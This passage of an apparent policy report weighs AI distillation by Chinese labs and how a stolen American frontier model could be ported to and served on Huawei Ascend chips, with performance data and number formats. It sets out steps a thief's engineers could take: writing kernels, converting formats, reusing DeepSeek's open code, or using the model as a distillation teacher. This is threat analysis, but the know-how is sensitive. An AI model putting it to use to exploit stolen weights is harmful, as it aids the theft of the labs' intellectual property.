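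CNAS tried to judge the gain from distillation by the volume of text. It cited an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS wrote that even split three ways, this exceeded "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model, but an equal share would be only 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek also accounted for less than 1% of the February exchanges, so if all exchanges were about the same length, it took only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 set. CNAS's argument is stronger for the later campaigns. At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would come to 110 to 300 billion tokens, though some of those exchanges only served customers.

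A direct test would be to train a Chinese lab's model twice, with and without the distilled data, but CNAS points out that outsiders lack both the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost. Delays at the labs offer indirect evidence. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Another source said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If these anonymous accounts are right, distillation gave the labs something they could not easily replace, and American companies can take away at least part of it, whereas they have no comparable way to take back a stolen file.

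### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

The 2026 accusations concern model outputs, and none of the cases above is a confirmed theft of a current closed frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a company may not notice the copying or may choose not to announce it.

The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023, but Meta had recently begun sharing them with selected researchers, and the model was not the most capable of its time. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Those secrets concerned Google's AI chips and data centres rather than a model's weights, though such knowledge would help someone trying to run a model built for Google's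 chips. These cases make a stolen frontier model in Chinese hands a possibility to plan for, whereas distilled models are probably already in use.

### How large a stolen model might be

American labs generally keep the size of their closed models secret. Reports in 2023 put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has not confirmed that figure, and it is little help in estimating the size of 2026 models. Large Chinese models offer a rough guide. LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion. But Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. If the company is right, models of similar ability can differ up to fourfold in size. One to several trillion parameters seems a reasonable guess for a closed American model, but the actual number could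 be well outside that range.

This uncertainty has little effect on whether a stolen model would fit on Chinese hardware. At 8 bits per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model fits on 24 chips with 128 GB of memory each, and a 10-trillion-parameter model fits on 79. Huawei's 384-chip supernode could hold the larger model and have 39 TB left for the KV cache.

The number of parameters the model uses for each token matters more for speed, and labs keep that secret too. By the simple calculation used earlier, one 950DT could reread Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters at most about 38 times a second. If a closed model used 300 billion, the limit would be about 13 times a second. Spreading the model over more chips would raise the limit, but each copy would then take up more of the fleet.

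### Porting a stolen model to Ascend

DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend before releasing it. The speeds it published in December, about 138 tokens a second per request, come from V4.1 Flash running on DeepSeek's own software. Cunningham's serving comparison of the GB300 and the 950DT also uses V4 Flash, V4 Pro and LongCat 2.0. He considers DeepSeek's ratio of four to one a reasonable planning figure for a deployment optimised for Ascend. None of these figures transfers directly to a foreign model whose designers never considered Huawei chips.

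A stolen model would probably run slower at first, by an uncertain amount. Software alone made a nearly fivefold difference in the SemiAnalysis tests on Nvidia's GB300, so a port could plausibly reach only a third of the tuned speed. At that speed, DeepSeek's Ascend fleet would process about 1.0 to 1.6 trillion tokens a day with a model as demanding as V4 Pro, a third of Cunningham's estimate. The gap could also be smaller, because American labs also have reasons to save memory bandwidth, and some of their savings would carry over.

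Much of the porting work is writing kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices or comparing a token with earlier ones. Nvidia's kernels do not run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei supplies kernels for common operations, but an unusual form of attention may need a new one, and a generic substitute can leave much of the chip idle. Engineers must also convert the weights if the chip lacks the model's number format.

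Operators then have to decide which chips hold which experts. Some experts get far more traffic than others, so an operator may copy the busy ones onto several chips and keep experts that often work together close to each other on the network. An arrangement for Nvidia's 72-chip rack will not suit a supernode of 384 chips with slower links. The operator can find a better arrangement by recording which experts real requests use, but this takes time and realistic traffic.

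The KV cache needs similar attention. The model's design fixes how much data each token adds to the cache, and the thief cannot easily change that without retraining. If each token adds twice as much as in a Chinese model, the same memory holds half as many conversations. The serving software can still choose which parts to keep in fast memory, which to move to storage and when to reuse them. These choices matter a great deal for agents, which send the same long history again and again. In DeepSeek's December figures, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, most of which benefited from caching, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

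DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer shortens the work of porting a stolen model to Chinese chips because it gives every Chinese operator a working example. The code covers kernels, communication between chips, memory management and request scheduling, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and reuse it. A thief's engineers could keep most of the scheduling and communication code and concentrate on whatever is peculiar to the stolen model. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so an operator with a few of those could run the stolen model on both kinds of hardware and compare the answers, which would help catch subtle errors in the port. The code would help most with models designed like DeepSeek's, while a model built for Google's or Amazon's chips would probably need more new code.

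A lab that finds the port too slow for wide use could still use the stolen model as a teacher. It would need no fake accounts, and it could record the model's full reasoning and the probability the model gives to every possible next token, neither of which an American company would normally show a customer. If DeepSeek's fleet ran the stolen model at a tenth of the speed Cunningham estimates for V4 Pro, it could process 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for the February campaigns, in about a day. The lab could then use the results to train a model designed for Ascend, if it had the chips for that training.

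## How fast Huawei's Ascend chips serve large models

Most published speeds for Ascend chips come from Huawei, which sells them, or from DeepSeek, which builds its models and serving software to suit the chips. By these companies' figures, a 950DT serves DeepSeek's smaller model about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and users still get quick answers. Outsiders have found that large models work on Ascend chips but have published much less about speed.

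### Huawei's 2025 results on the CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (June 2025) describes how a Huawei team served DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model from that January, on the 384-chip supernode. The team split the work among three pools of hardware. One pool of chips did only prefill, another did only decode, and the third was ordinary memory in the host computers, which held KV caches. An operator can enlarge any pool separately, for instance by adding prefill chips when users start sending longer documents. Every chip can reach the shared cache over the supernode's network, so any free prefill chip can handle a returning user's request. In the test, 96 chips did prefill in groups of 16, and a single group of 160 did decode.

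With prompts of about 4,000 tokens and the weights converted to INT8, each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second. In decode, it generated 1,943 tokens a second when the gap between one user's tokens had to stay under 50 milliseconds, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. At those rates, the chip could serve about 97 users at 20 tokens a second each, or 8 users at 67. All AI chips face this trade-off between total output and speed per user, so a throughput figure is hard to interpret without the speed at which it was measured.

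These results depended on the size of the system as well as on the chip. Kun Tan, who directs a Huawei software laboratory, compared the CloudMatrix with Nvidia's 72-chip rack in slides for a Paris workshop, *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025). One 910C has 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the Nvidia chip has 7.9, but the whole CloudMatrix has 1,229 TB/s compared with 576 for the Nvidia rack. Tan also listed link bandwidth per chip as 2.8 TB/s for Huawei and 1.8 for Nvidia, but his total for the whole system matches only if Huawei's figure is in terabits, which agrees with the slower links described earlier.

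### CANN, TileLang and DeepSeek's libraries

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced within hours that the model ran on its 950PR and 950DT chips. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen) reported DeepSeek's warning that throughput would be limited until 950PR supernodes shipped in quantity in the second half of the year.

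In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) of SemiAnalysis gave the first outside account of how the model ran. They examined a trace of V4 Flash running on sixteen 950DTs. A trace records what each part of the chip does from moment to moment. The 950 processor has matrix cores for large multiplications and vector cores for smaller jobs such as rescaling numbers, and the two can run separate programs at the same time. A small CPU on the chip plans irregular work, and a communication engine exchanges data with other chips without taking time from the cores.

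CANN is designed to keep all these parts busy at once. In the trace, the chip computed V4's "shared" expert, which every token uses, at the same time as the experts the router chose, so the shared expert added no time. CANN also merges some calculations with the transfers that feed them, so the chip can start calculating before all its data has arrived.

Shan and colleagues concluded that V4 worked properly on release day on only two software systems, CANN and Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, CUDA had been the only one. On AMD's MI355X, a rival to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, V4 Pro at first gave each user one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mostly by replacing generic kernels with specialised ones. This is probably the best public evidence of what happens when engineers move a large model to chips whose software hasn't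 been prepared for it. A team porting a stolen model could start just as badly, and would lack the public documentation and outside help that AMD had.

Nvidia made mistakes too. Its serving program, TensorRT-LLM, could not handle the larger numerical representation that V4 Pro uses for each token. Nvidia's engineers removed the error check instead of fixing the fault, so for more than a week the program's default settings produced corrupted answers without crashing.

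On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released its own low-level software for Ascend, developed with Huawei's help. Its central piece is TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels that can be compiled for different makes of chip. TileLang already supported Nvidia, AMD and Apple hardware, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). Adding Ascend means a chipmaker's engineers need to adapt one compiler rather than every kernel.

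DeepSeek also converted its main libraries. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices and accepts the same commands as the Nvidia version, so programs that use it need few changes. DeepSeek claims it reached 99.8% of the 950DT's rated speed in some conditions, using the 16-bit BF16 format, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). The result is impressive for a new chip, but it is more relevant to prefill and training than to decode, which uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Another library, DeepEP-Ascend, carries tokens between experts on different chips. DeepSeek measured the library's speed on an experimental set-up that engineers had tuned by hand, according to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026).

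Exame also cites a report by The Information that Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and take its suggestions on chip design. DeepSeek's results are close to a best case for Ascend because the same people have influenced the model, the serving software and, increasingly, the chip.

### DeepSeek's figures for the 950DT

DeepSeek first released DeepInfer in October 2026, with test results for Nvidia chips only, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. The program reduces computation in two main ways. A small draft model proposes five tokens at a time, and a second component predicts which ones the main model will accept, so that the chip checks only the likely ones. DeepSeek says this raises throughput by 4 to 7% on real traffic. In prefill, DeepInfer reruns only the last 128 tokens of a prompt through the decoder layers, which nearly halves the computation.

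On 1 December DeepSeek added the code it uses on Ascend. The figures mentioned earlier, 98,000 input tokens per request and about 138 output tokens a second per stream, came from two hours of live traffic on V4.1 Flash, with a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token. The hardware was a 950DT system, model number PC16 UBL128, according to ITHome's *国产算力换挡提速*. This is apparently the 128-chip supernode that DeepSeek and Huawei had been optimising together.

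The short wait depends heavily on the cache. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports a 97.2% hit rate for DeepSeek's cache and a prefill speed of 26,030 tokens a second for the chip. At that hit rate, a prompt of 98,000 tokens has about 2,700 uncached tokens, which one chip processes in about a tenth of a second. Without the cache, the same prompt would take 3.8 seconds of chip time, and the operator would need about 36 times as many prefill chips. An intelligence service processing intercepted documents would benefit much less from caching than agents do, because most of its text would be new.

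DeepSeek's repository covers offline use and the core of a large service, but a complete online service also needs a KV cache system, software to split prefill and decode across machines, and load balancing, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. DeepSeek said in October that these parts were too closely tied to its internal systems to release. Another operator would have to build or buy them. Huawei sells cache storage, and its 2025 paper describes a working design.

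TecnoAndroid also reports decode speeds per chip, but these are less certain than the live figures because they are missing from DeepSeek's announcement as ITHome quoted it. Each chip generated 2,469 tokens a second when DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 32 chips, and about 6,800 after it spread them over 64 chips and updated the software.

| Date | Measured by | Chip and model | Prompt length | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second per chip | Users per chip |
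|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Huawei | 910C, R1 | about 4,000 | 20 | 1,943 | 97 |
| June 2025 | Huawei | 910C, R1 | about 4,000 | 67 | 538 | 8 |
| Before December 2026 | DeepSeek, via TecnoAndroid | 950DT in groups of 32, V4.1 Flash | not reported | 200 | 2,469 | 12 |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek, via TecnoAndroid | 950DT in groups of 64, V4.1 Flash | not reported | 212 | about 6,800 | 32 |
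| December 2026 | DeepSeek, live traffic | 950DT, V4.1 Flash | 98,000, mostly cached | 138 | not published | |

The last column is the output per chip divided by the speed per user. Part of the improvement from 2025 to 2026 comes from the smaller model, because V4 Flash has fewer than half of R1's 671 billion parameters. Live users got 138 tokens a second, compared with 212 in the test. DeepSeek may have chosen to serve more people at once, or real conversations may be harder to serve than the test workload.

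The claim that DeepSeek's clusters serve 155 trillion tokens a day, which TecnoAndroid connects to the December results, is not evidence of what Ascend chips can do. ServerNews had already reported that number in October, for a single cluster, when DeepSeek had published tests only on Nvidia chips. The number is also 15 to 50 times the 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day that Cunningham estimated in the summer for DeepSeek's API and enterprise products, though his estimate left out the free chat service.

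Much of the difference could come from cached tokens. If 97.2% of the 155 trillion came from the cache, the chips computed only about 4.3 trillion. Demand has presumably grown as well, since 155 trillion tokens a day would be about 1.6 billion requests at 98,000 tokens per request. A daily token count that includes cached text is a poor measure of a fleet's computing work and isn't comparable with one that excludes it.

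### Why spreading experts over 64 chips helps

A 950DT has much less compute than a Blackwell chip but half the Blackwell's memory bandwidth, so decoding should read as few weights as possible for each token. V4 Flash shows how spreading the experts across chips does this. It has 43 layers with 256 experts each, and its weights take about 280 GB in INT8, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)*, a guide from the Chinese cloud-software company Alauda. V4.1 Flash probably has a similar structure. In each layer, the group of chips works as follows.

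1. Each chip stores the conversations of its own users and compares their newest tokens with the earlier ones.
2. The router chooses six experts for each token, and the chip sends the token's data to whichever chips hold those experts.
3. Each chip runs its experts on all the tokens that arrive, whichever user they belong to.
4. The results go back to the chip that holds the conversation, which combines them and starts on the next layer.

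With 32 chips, each holds eight of a layer's 256 experts, or about 8.8 GB of weights in all. At 4 TB/s, reading them takes 2.2 milliseconds, a large part of the 5 milliseconds in which each user expects a new token. With 64 chips, each holds four experts per layer and reading them takes 1.1 milliseconds, which leaves time to serve more users.

With more users, each read of the weights serves more tokens. The 32-chip group served about 395 users at once, and an average expert handled about nine tokens each time a chip read that expert's weights. With 64 chips and about 2,050 users, it handled 48. The weights read per token fell from about 0.7 GB to 0.14 GB, and the draft model, which these figures leave out, lowers that further. The reported speed is therefore plausible, because at 6,800 tokens a second a chip with 4 TB/s of bandwidth can read nearly 0.6 GB per token. Weights would take up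 less than a quarter of that, leaving the rest for KV caches.

Nvidia's chips also benefit from spreading the experts widely, which Shan and colleagues found was the main reason for the GB300's strong results in its 72-chip rack. Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers, with eight chips each, had to use a slower network much sooner. The method therefore helps Huawei's chips most when the alternative is a small Huawei server, and doesn't give them an advantage over an Nvidia rack.

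The method's first limit is network delay. Decode moves little data. V4 Flash represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so with 32 users a chip sends about 135 MB per step in a 16-bit format, which takes just over 0.1 milliseconds at 1 TB/s. But 43 layers with two exchanges each make 86 exchanges per step. If each were ten microseconds late, the step would take nearly 0.9 milliseconds longer, or 18% of the time between tokens. In a simple implementation for V4 Flash, the exchanges can take close to half the time, according to Shan and colleagues. DeepSeek therefore wrote a kernel that handles the experts in waves, so that some compute while others send or receive data.

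Uneven traffic is another problem, because every chip must wait for the slowest one in each layer. With only four experts per layer on a chip, one popular expert makes more difference than it would among eight. Operators who copy the busiest experts onto several chips must keep adjusting the copies as users' topics change. A failure also affects more people. If one chip in a group of 64 stops, about 2,000 users may have to wait while the operator moves their conversations elsewhere.

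A very large model needs a larger group of chips. If V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights were stored in 8 bits each and split across 64 chips, each chip would hold 25 GB and take about 6 milliseconds to read it. That alone would limit each user to about 160 tokens a second without a draft model. Cutting the reading time back to 1.1 milliseconds would take about 370 chips, so most exchanges between chips would cross between the 128-chip supernodes that DeepSeek uses. A model of 3 trillion parameters spread across one full supernode would also need about 6 milliseconds per reading. That is fast enough for most work, but each chip could serve fewer users than with V4.1 Flash.

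The method also needs many simultaneous users. DeepSeek's smallest efficient arrangement has 128 chips, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode. An agency running a private copy of a stolen model for a few dozen analysts could not keep that many chips busy, so each answer would use far more chip time. It could instead use fewer chips and accept slower answers.

### Does one Nvidia chip equal four Ascends?

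Liang Wenfeng's comparison of 16,000 Ascends to 4,000 Nvidia chips implies a ratio of four to one, but the ratio varies a good deal depending on the comparison.

| Comparison with the 950DT | Ascends per Nvidia chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | specifications |
| Peak FP8 arithmetic (GB200) | about 5.9 | specifications, via TecnoAndroid |
| Serving V4 and LongCat 2.0 (GB300) | 2.9 to 3.3 | Cunningham's model |
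| Decode of V4.1 Flash at equal speed per user (GB200) | 3.3 | DeepSeek, via TecnoAndroid |
| Prefill of V4.1 Flash (Blackwell) | 3 | DeepSeek, via TecnoAndroid |
| Revenue per chip-hour (Blackwell) | 2.2 to 2.7 | DeepSeek, via ServerNews and TecnoAndroid |

The GB200 is the rack version of the B200 and has the same memory bandwidth as the newer GB300. By these figures, Liang's four-to-one rule slightly underrates the 950DT when it serves a model that DeepSeek has tuned for it. TecnoAndroid says the December results refute the rule, but 3.3 to one is close to it. The prefill result is better than the chips' arithmetic speed would suggest, perhaps because they spend some time on memory and communication even in prefill.

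The revenue figures are harder to interpret. DeepSeek reports revenue of $17.60 an hour for a 950DT at off-peak prices, compared with the $38 it reported for an Nvidia chip in October, according to ServerNews. TecnoAndroid gives the figures as about €15 and €41. If a Blackwell chip is three times as fast in both stages, it should earn about three times as much from the same traffic. It earns less than that, which suggests that the two systems handled different requests. Cached tokens bring in revenue but need almost no computing, so a higher share of them would raise revenue on any chip.

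Cunningham also checked the ratio against a SemiAnalysis test of Nvidia hardware, in which a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or about 12,700 a second per chip. His realistic estimate for DeepSeek's fleet running V4 Pro is equivalent to 2,200 to 3,500 tokens a second per Ascend, so one Nvidia chip would equal 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends. He settled on three to five, noting that the test favoured Nvidia with shorter prompts, faster settings and software written for its chips.

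How DeepSeek's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's Blackwell depends on which Ascend chips it has. Cunningham estimates that in 16-bit arithmetic, 16,000 of the older 910Cs match 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, or about three 910Cs per Blackwell. For the 950 series, the estimate is 4.5 to 5.1 chips per Blackwell. The newer chips do worse in 16-bit arithmetic because Huawei designed them for 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

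The ratio would probably be less favourable to Huawei for a stolen model. If a port reached only a third of the speed of tuned software, as seemed plausible earlier, one Blackwell chip would match about ten 950DTs, roughly the ratio Cunningham estimates for training.

### Energy per token

Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, although it takes several 950DTs to match one GB300's output. He estimates that the older 910C uses about three times as much energy per token. The 950DT would be much more energy-efficient than the CloudMatrix. Nvidia's rack did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt as the CloudMatrix, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

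Matching the GB300's energy per token would be hard for the 950DT once networking and cooling are included. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B200 uses 2.17 kW, including its share of the data centre's other equipment. If the GB300 needs about the same and does three times the work of a 950DT, the 950DT could draw only about 0.7 kW in all. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's fleet would use about 23 MW if it consisted of CloudMatrix supernodes, or 1.4 kW for each 910C, about twice the 950DT's limit. His comparison of energy per token may leave out much of the equipment around the chips.

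Energy per token also depends on how fast each user's answer arrives. In SemiAnalysis tests, a B200 running DeepSeek V4 produced about 24.7 million tokens a second per megawatt with about 175 simultaneous users and 2.3 million with about four. Comparing chips at different speeds per user could therefore make either company's chip look ten times as efficient. Even if Huawei's chips turn out to use somewhat more energy, the number of chips seems more likely than electricity to limit how widely China can use a model, because China has plenty of electricity.

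### Which results are independent?

None of the Ascend speeds in these comparisons comes from a tester without a stake in the result. Cunningham is independent, but he calculated his ratios from specifications and reported utilisation. Shan and colleagues studied how V4 ran on the 950DT without publishing its throughput. They said that they had performance numbers for Huawei's chips and planned to compare them with Nvidia's H200 and B200 on the same test. (The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory.)

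V4 Flash also runs on older Ascends outside DeepSeek's own service. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)* describes how Alauda ran a version with 4-bit weights, which take up about 151 GB, on eight Ascend 910B4 cards with 32 GB of memory each. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, part of the documentation for the open-source serving program vLLM, explains how to run the INT8 version on a single eight-card Ascend server. An ordinary Chinese company or office can therefore run a competent model without DeepSeek's engineers, but neither guide shows that a busy service could run cheaply this way.

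SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark is a suitable test for the larger question. It replays real coding sessions in which the history grows with each turn and the cache supplies most of each request, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*. This resembles DeepSeek's live traffic. In a SemiAnalysis test of V4 Pro, the H200 processed 2,497 tokens a second per chip, with each user receiving 153 tokens a second. About three users at that speed would receive only 460 tokens a second in total, so most of the 2,497 must be prompt text. Comparing that figure with the 950DT's 6,800 generated tokens would make the H200 look far slower than it is.

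A fair test would run V4 Pro on 64 and 128 chips of the 950DT and on Nvidia's racks, with the same requests and speed per user. It would count new, cached and generated tokens separately, measure the whole system's power use, and check the answers against a reference copy of the model. It should also include long documents the system has not processed before, because DeepSeek's results depend heavily on caching. An outsider may soon be able to run such a test without Huawei's permission. Huawei planned to put the 950DT on its cloud service in August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026), and TechNode reported in December that Huawei Cloud was offering its Ascend 950 service overseas.

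To estimate how fast Ascend chips would serve a stolen model, testers would need a large model that wasn't designed for Ascend. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra would be a reasonable stand-in for an American lab's closed model. A competent team could port it to the 950DT and record its speed after a day, a month and three months, as SemiAnalysis did with V4 on AMD's chips.

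## Number formats and low-precision serving

Because the Ascend 910C lacks FP8, Huawei had to convert DeepSeek-R1 to INT8 before serving it on the CloudMatrix 384. Someone who steals an American model may have to convert it without help from the people who trained it. A model carefully converted to 8 bits seems to lose almost no quality, but at 4 bits the loss depends heavily on the format.

### How chips store numbers

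A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, several give the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and the rest give the mantissa, which holds its digits. More exponent bits widen the range a format can cover, and more mantissa bits make the steps between numbers finer. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. FP8 has two common versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. Chips normally use the more precise E4M3 to run a model and the wider-ranging E5M2 for the backward pass of training.

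INT8 stores a whole number from −128 to 127, and the software keeps a separate scale to multiply it by. Because INT8 has no exponent, the steps between representable values are the same size for large and small numbers.

Huawei's HiFloat8 format varies the split between exponent and mantissa bits. Mid-sized numbers get three mantissa bits, and very large and very small ones get one or none. Luo, Zhang and colleagues designed it so that one 8-bit format could handle both the forward and backward passes of training (*Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning*, 2024). It covers 38 powers of two, almost as many as FP16's 40.

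| Format | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | Gap to the next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 65,504 | 0.00000006 | at most 0.1% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 448 | 0.002 | at most 12.5% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 57,344 | 0.000015 | at most 25% |
| HiFloat8 | 32,768 | 0.00000024 | at most 12.5% for mid-sized values, 100% for the smallest |
| INT8 | 127 × scale | 1 × scale | always 1 × scale |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 6 × scale | 0.5 × scale | 0.5 to 2 × scale |

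The percentages for FP16 and FP8 leave out the values closest to zero, where the steps become coarser.

The best 8-bit format depends on how the stored values are distributed. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, measured how accurately each format stores the values in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. INT8 stored the weights most accurately. Most of them are between 0.002 and 0.03 in magnitude, with almost no extreme values, and INT8 can represent 256 values between −1 and 1, compared with 113 for E4M3. Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, include a few values far larger than the rest, and E4M3 stored them more accurately than INT8.

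### Sharing a scale among neighbouring values

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. In E2M1, the usual FP4, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Few real weights are close to any of these, so 4-bit formats divide a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a layer's weights) into short groups and store a scale for each group.

- In MXFP4, an open industry standard, 32 values share a scale that must be a power of two. Each value takes 4.25 bits on average.
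- In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 values share a scale stored in FP8, and a second scale covers the whole tensor. Each value takes 4.5 bits.
- In Huawei's HiFloat4, 64 values share a scale. One extra bit can double it for each run of eight values, and another for each run of four. The values themselves go up in even steps of 0.25, from 0 to 1.75, and take 4.5 bits each.

MXFP8 applies the first scheme to 8-bit values, which take 8.25 bits each including the scales. The scales add a little to the earlier memory estimates. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes 0.8 TB at 4 bits per parameter but 0.9 TB at 4.5 bits, which is slightly too much for seven chips with 128 GB each.

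The first column of the next table lists eight weights. Their largest absolute value is 0.90, so the INT8 scale is 0.90 ÷ 127, or about 0.0071. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 4, −11, 17, −7, 30, −127, 47 and 14. The chip later multiplies these integers by 0.0071 to approximately recover the original weights.

MXFP4 divides the largest weight magnitude by the format's largest value, 0.90 ÷ 6 = 0.15, and rounds the result up to a power of two, 0.25. On that scale, −0.90 becomes −3.6, rounds to −4 and comes back as −1.00. NVFP4 can use a scale of 0.15, so −0.90 comes back exactly. HiFloat4 starts with 0.90 ÷ 7, rounded to 0.125. Its extra bits raise this scale to 0.25 for the first four weights and 0.5 for the last four, so the smaller weights get finer steps.

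| Original | FP8 (E4M3) | INT8 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.08 | −0.078 | −0.078 | −0.125 | −0.075 | −0.063 |
| 0.12 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| −0.05 | −0.051 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.075 | −0.063 |
| 0.21 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.250 |
| −0.90 | −0.875 | −0.900 | −1.000 | −0.900 | −0.875 |
| 0.33 | 0.344 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
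| 0.10 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.125 |

Real groups contain more than eight numbers, and the example fills the remaining places with zeros. If the −0.90 were −90, as can happen among activations, the INT8 step would grow to 0.71 and the other seven numbers would all round to zero. FP8 would store those seven the same way as before. Short groups limit this loss of precision in the 4-bit formats, because an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group.

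NVFP4 comes closest to the original weights in this example, but eight numbers are too few to show which format is generally more accurate. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference*, converted large random matrices and found that NVFP4's mean squared error was 1.32 times HiFloat4's, and MXFP4's was 1.89 times HiFloat4's. They also estimate that HiFloat4 adds only about a third as much circuitry to a chip as NVFP4, partly because HiFloat4's larger groups need fewer scale multiplications. Saving circuitry matters more to Huawei than to Nvidia because SMIC's circuits are less dense. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) applies the same layout to training.

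### Which chips support which formats

| Chip | Low-precision floating-point formats |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | none (INT8 only) |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR and 950DT | FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4, HiFloat formats |
| Nvidia H100 | FP8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4, NVFP4 |
| AMD MI350 series | FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4 |

Other Chinese chips, such as those from Cambricon, Moore Threads and Baidu's Kunlunxin, differ from one another in number formats and software, according to Cunningham. An operator with several makes of chip might have to convert and test a stolen model separately for each.

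On a 910C, the alternative to converting an FP8 model to INT8 is to run it in FP16. FP16 can represent every FP8 value exactly, but it doubles the memory the weights need. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters need at least 6 chips at 8 bits and 11 in FP16, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs at least 13 and 25. FP16 also doubles the data the chip must read for each token, which halves the 910C's decode limit in the earlier 48-billion-parameter example to about 33 tokens a second. FP16 arithmetic is slower too. Throughput figures in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* imply that the 910C reaches about 1.5 PFLOPS in INT8, roughly twice its FP16 speed.

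The 950 series removes this particular problem, and DeepSeek had prepared for it. In August 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1 in a variant of FP8 that uses power-of-two scales, as MXFP8 does, and said the format was for domestic chips due soon. Huawei announced the 950 series, with support for MXFP8, the following month. Cunningham says DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, so V4 should need no conversion to run in 8 bits on a 950. Operators of older Ascends still convert V4 Flash, either entirely to INT8 or to 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations.

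A stolen model might arrive in a format that no Ascend chip supports, most likely NVFP4. In principle, a thief could convert its 4-bit values to INT8 or FP8 without loss, as long as the software kept Nvidia's scale for every 16 values. But this would nearly double the memory needed, and Huawei's standard INT8 kernels might not be suitable because they use one scale for a whole channel. Rounding the weights again into MXFP4 or HiFloat4 would save memory but add new rounding errors to those from NVFP4.

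### Converting a model without its training data

Post-training quantisation converts a finished model to a lower-precision number format without further training or any of the original training text. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) and the earlier CloudMatrix paper describe how Huawei and its partners quantised DeepSeek's models this way. The two accounts differ in detail, but the work has roughly six steps.

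1. The engineers choose which parts to convert. The large matrix multiplications in attention and in the experts go to INT8, since they take most of the time and memory. Sensitive parts that cost little, such as the router that picks experts, stay in BF16 (a 16-bit format with a wider range than FP16) or FP32.
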